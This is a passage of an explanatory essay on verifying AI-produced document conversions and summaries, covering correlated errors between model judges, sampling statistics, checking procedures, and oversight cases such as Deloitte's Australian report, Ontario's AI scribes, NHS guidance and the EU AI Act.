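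Links from the summary to the source help readers find invented, overstated or stripped-down claims. They don't show what the summary leaves out, but the program can also highlight source passages that have no link. Most of these will be sensible omissions, so it helps to start with the sections that matter most to the reader's decision.

### Asking a second model

A second model's check of the first one's work is not fully independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on the wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

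Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

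n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is their average correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained 2.2 for nine models judging how two sentences were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong.

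Voting among models can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. For someone checking a document, that is a reason to collect every warning instead of taking a vote. A warning that names a missing passage is easy to confirm, so it is enough for one model to flag the passage, even if 14 others miss it.

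How much a second checker adds depends on how often both miss the same omission. If each misses a share q and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q).

Suppose two checkers each find 60% of the omissions, so the miss rate q is 0.4. If their misses were independent, together they would find 84%. With the correlation of 0.56 between the leading models, they would find 71%. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and much weaker ones, which would give 82%. But a weaker model is unlikely to find 60% on its own, so choosing one only because it is different may not help.

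These experiments used exam questions and judgements about short texts. None measured how often models miss the same lost clause, and the correlation between models' errors could be higher or lower for omissions. Still, switching to another company's model is weak protection. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automatic judge also tended to be wrong in the same cases. A plain text comparison is a better complement because it doesn't interpret the text. The second model also needs to read the original file itself, rather than text from the same extractor.

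### How much a sample can show

Looking up all 240 items by hand takes time, so an employee may check a random 30. If m items are missing, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of n is

1 − C(240 − m, n) / C(240, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Assuming that nobody overlooks a missing item that is in the sample, the chances are:

| Missing items | 30 checked | 120 checked |
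|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 75% |
| 12 | 81% | over 99.9% |

A sample of 30 is therefore a reasonable test for widespread damage but a poor one for a single lost condition. The employee should check every item whose loss could do serious harm and sample only the rest, always selecting items from the original report.

Sampling is more useful for judging a process over many documents. If 1% of items were lost, the chance of drawing 300 at random without finding a loss would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that checks 300 random items and finds no loss can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 1%. If it finds one loss, it needs about 475 items in total to say the same. The items should come from many reports, since 300 items from two reports are weak evidence about the next hundred reports.

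Counting the paragraphs in each chapter or comparing the text with the original reliably reveals a lost paragraph, whereas checking a sample of items can miss it. If the paragraph contained two of the 240 items, a random sample of 30 has a 23.5% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 30 consecutive items is worse, because they cover only about four of the 30 pages. If the paragraph explained the reasons for a decision and contained no figures, names, dates or conditions, no sample of items, however large, can reveal that it is gone.

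### A procedure for a preservation task

1. Save a protected copy of the original and write down exactly what may change.
2. From that copy, count the headings, paragraphs, tables, rows, notes, links and formulas in each chapter. List the items whose loss would do serious harm.
3. Use a script or patch edits. If the model has to regenerate text, work chapter by chapter and lock the clauses that must stay the same.
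4. Compare the counts, and find the reason for every difference.
5. Compare the text line by line. If there are too many differences to read, match the numbers, names, dates and limiting words, and read the passages where they differ.
6. Look up every item on the list in the new version.
7. Repair any loss by copying the passage from the original, not by having the model regenerate the document.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after the repairs.

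Checking can stop when every item on the list is present and every remaining difference was requested. If unexplained differences remain after a second attempt, it is better to go back to the original and make the changes by hand.

### A procedure for a summary

1. Write down who will read the summary and what they have to decide.
2. Before seeing any summary, list the facts in the source that could affect that decision, including exceptions, amounts, deadlines and doubts.
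3. Give the model this list and ask for a summary in which each statement links to its source passage.
4. Have a program confirm that the quoted passages exist. Open the passage behind every rule, figure and recommendation, and look for a condition or doubt that the summary left out.
5. Check each item on the list against the summary.
6. Read the unlinked passages in the most important sections. For a summary with a lot at stake, also ask a second model to quote any passage that could change the decision.
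7. Add what is missing from the source itself, and check the links of any sentence that has changed.

The check is complete when the summary contains every item on the list, the source supports every statement, and another look through the unlinked passages reveals nothing that would change the reader's decision. If the summary is too long by then, the reader is better off making that decision from the source.

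## How organisations can divide the work and the responsibility

In a company, one person may request the document, another run the model and a third approve the result, and each may assume that one of the others has compared it with the original. Companies usually respond with a rule that a person must review AI output. Barry's *AI Plays Telephone With Your Workplace Documents* quotes two practitioners, who give their impressions rather than survey results. A software executive says that most organisations have some human review, and a Gartner consultant says that almost none of them verify output systematically.

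A review rule does little unless the reviewer can carry it out. A manager with four hours to approve 20 reports like the example has 12 minutes for each, while a full comparison takes about an hour and a half. Besides enough time, the manager needs the original, because nothing in the new report shows what is missing, and a list of things to check, because otherwise they will tend to check whatever is easy to see. The manager also needs the authority to reject a report even if the client is waiting for it, because a signature from someone who could not have refused is weak evidence that the report is intact.

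### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the US$290,000 price.

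Deloitte said in a letter, later released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), that its team had used AI for two publishing tasks just before delivering the report. The team used it to shorten a summary of a court case. They also gave the model the full source list and the draft citations, and had it complete the citations and format them to a style guide.

Formatting citations mostly means preserving what is already there, but the known errors in Deloitte's report were inventions and alterations, not omissions. Letters and emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the report, describe two cited books that don't exist and a real article with the wrong title. The report also attributed to a judge a quotation that does not appear in the court's orders, and cited the case under the number of an unrelated migration case. Deloitte confirmed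 that AI tools had caused errors in the citations, and later also corrected the case summary.

At least two reviews had failed to stop these errors. Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI output against source materials, and says that their review corrected some errors but not all. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also looked at the references. Three days before the final report was due, it sent Deloitte a list of 12 initial formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The list did not cover whether the cited works existed.

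A later footnote-by-footnote check, also among the department's released papers, found several works that nobody could locate. But it flagged a wrong number for an ombudsman's report in two footnotes and marked the same wrong number as accurate in a third. A reviewer therefore needs a rule for what counts as correct as well as a list of items to check.

The department had approved one use of AI in advance, a tool for analysing computer code, after Deloitte set out its risks and safeguards. Deloitte had not told the department about using AI for formatting. An approval process can easily miss such uses if people assume that only difficult tasks are risky.

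The department demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587. Deloitte said it had told the department what caused the errors, but the department disputed this because nobody had mentioned AI. In an October apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that a further corrected version replaced the first in February 2026.

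### How Ontario approved faulty AI scribes

The AI scribes that Ontario approved for its doctors lost content as well as inventing and altering it. Medical evaluators noticed this during the selection process. Ontario approved all 20 suppliers even though 17 of their systems had missed key mental health details in at least one test.

The evaluators had the source recordings and found the errors in the notes, but a poor accuracy score could not disqualify a supplier. The Auditor General of Ontario found that accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points (4%), while the supplier's presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). A supplier needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage, so a system with no points for accuracy could have scored up to 510 and passed.

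Supply Ontario, the agency responsible, disagreed with the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and said these would emphasise security and privacy.

Official guidelines told doctors to review each note, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore making this confirmation compulsory. That would record who approved a note, though a doctor could still confirm it without reading it carefully. The tests used simulated consultations, so they don't show how many errors reached real patients' records.

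### Delegating in stages

An organisation can avoid Ontario's mistake by deciding, before it sees any results, what share of each type of document it will accept being damaged. A document counts as damaged if it has lost or changed any item on a list made from the source. The organisation then tests the system on its own past documents, using the model, harness and instructions its employees will use.

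If p is the highest acceptable damage rate, the number of intact documents in a row needed to conclude with 95% confidence that the real rate is lower is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For three types of document, the illustrative limits would require these trials:

| Document | Highest acceptable damage rate | Intact documents in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 5% | 59 |
| Internal reports | 2% | 149 |
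| Contracts | 0.2% | 1,497 |

This test can also reject good systems. A model that damages 1% of reports is well within the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting 149 in a row right. A larger trial that allows a few failures would pass such a model more often. Few companies have 1,497 comparable contracts to test, so a model that handles contracts will probably have to stay under full review.

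The results then determine how much the model may do:

| Stage | The model's work | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Copies of old documents that nobody will send | Software compares every document, and a person examines every difference |
| Supervised use | Real documents | The same checks, before anything goes out |
| Sampled use | Real documents of a type that has met its limit | Software compares every document and holds back any with unexplained differences, and a person fully checks a random sample |

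Each type of document moves up a stage separately, because success with letters is little evidence that the AI will succeed with contracts. A serious loss in one type should move that type back a stage until someone finds the cause. Even in sampled use, a person should look up the items whose loss would do serious harm.

### Keeping records and testing again

The organisation should keep the original, the model's version and every later correction, along with a note of which model and harness produced the changes. If someone finds an error months later, the organisation can use these records to trace when it entered the document. The records would also help settle a disagreement like the one between Deloitte and its client about where AI had been used.

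A log of errors should record how many documents people checked, not only what they found. Otherwise a fall in the number of errors could mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking. To tell the difference, a manager can plant errors in copies of some documents and see how many the reviewers catch. The number of real errors is then roughly

real errors found / share of planted errors caught.

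If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and find six real ones in the same set of documents, there were probably about ten real errors. The estimate is too low if the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones.

A new version of the model calls for a new trial, and so does a change of product, even if the underlying model stays the same. GPT-5.5 did far better on the DocOps tasks in one harness than in another, so an executive in Barry's article goes too far in arguing that switching products solves nothing if the problem is in the model. The trial should include some documents that nobody used to refine the instructions, or the result will look better than everyday performance.

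### Who answers for the result

A named person has to answer for each document, but that responsibility doesn't give them the means to check it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription in social work. In a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, it reports that social workers assume full responsibility for these tools but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and on what a "human in the loop" means. Two social workers may therefore both approve a record after very different checks.

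A fairer arrangement makes the person who approves a document responsible for carrying out the agreed check. The manager who chose the system, set the damage limit and allotted the time is responsible for whether that check was good enough.

NHS England divides the work and responsibility in a similar way. Its guidance for clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (last edited in May 2026), makes the person who uses an AI scribe accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. That person must check every note soon enough for "a meaningful review" and correct any errors before adding the note to the record.

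NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards, which may include missing critical information. It lists automation bias as a risk, limits pilots to four months, and calls for continuing audits with data collected independently of the manufacturer. It warns that an NHS organisation may still be liable for a claim when a supplier's product contributed to the harm.

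These audits can conflict with patients' privacy. The suggested wording for patients promises to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the note. After that, an auditor can no longer compare the note with the conversation and may be unable to find an omission the clinician missed. Organisations could audit a random sample before deletion, if patients know about it and data protection rules allow it.

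### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the AI Act's human oversight rules as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

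Authority to reject is therefore an explicit requirement, while time and access to the source are not, though "support" could reasonably include both. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than either, because a reviewer who knows about the bias still can't find a missing clause without the original.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

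Even then, most document work will remain outside the rules, because reformatting a supplier's report is not a high-risk use. Within the areas listed in Annex III, the European Commission's *Article 6* also exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" and pose no significant risk of harm. The Act's explanatory notes (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*) list turning unstructured data into structured data as an example, and describe the risks of such tasks as limited.

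The evidence on content loss casts doubt on that description. If a system converts applications for a public benefit into a table and drops the line about a disability, the official who reads the table may wrongly refuse the claim. Arguably, such a system influences the decision and so doesn't qualify for the exemption. But according to the law firm Freshfields, providers declare for themselves that a system qualifies. A provider that thinks of conversion as clerical work may not consider the effect of a missing line.

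### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The most practical objection to all this is that checking takes as long as the work it replaces. For a full comparison by hand, that is nearly true. At the pace Bedi and colleagues measured, checking the example report takes about 90 minutes. A colleague who reformats it in Word needs two hours, at the cost assumed earlier. These are the savings with different checks, if running the model takes none of the employee's time:

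| Check (illustrative) | Minutes of human work | Minutes saved out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison by hand | 90 | 30 |
| The 40 most important items by hand | 15 | 105 |
| Software comparison, with 12 differences to examine at 30 seconds each | 6 | 114 |

The full comparison by hand also misses a lot, since the clinicians in that study found only half of the omissions. For a task that should leave the wording unchanged, software is cheaper and more thorough, so the objection mostly fails. It is somewhat stronger if the software flags hundreds of harmless differences. Setting up the comparison also takes time, but the company can spread that time over all its reports.

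Checking can also become a bottleneck when AI increases output. If a company goes from 10 reports a week to 40, the time needed for full comparisons by hand rises from 15 hours to 60, which is too much for one reviewer. With the software comparison, 40 reports take four hours. A company that plans only for the time saved in writing will end up with a queue of unchecked reports or reviewers who skim them.

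Summaries are harder to check quickly because someone has to judge which omissions matter. The clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues took just over 11 minutes to check each one, even with software to help. At that rate, the AI would save less than four minutes on a summary that a clinician could write in 15, but more than 45 minutes on one that would take an hour.
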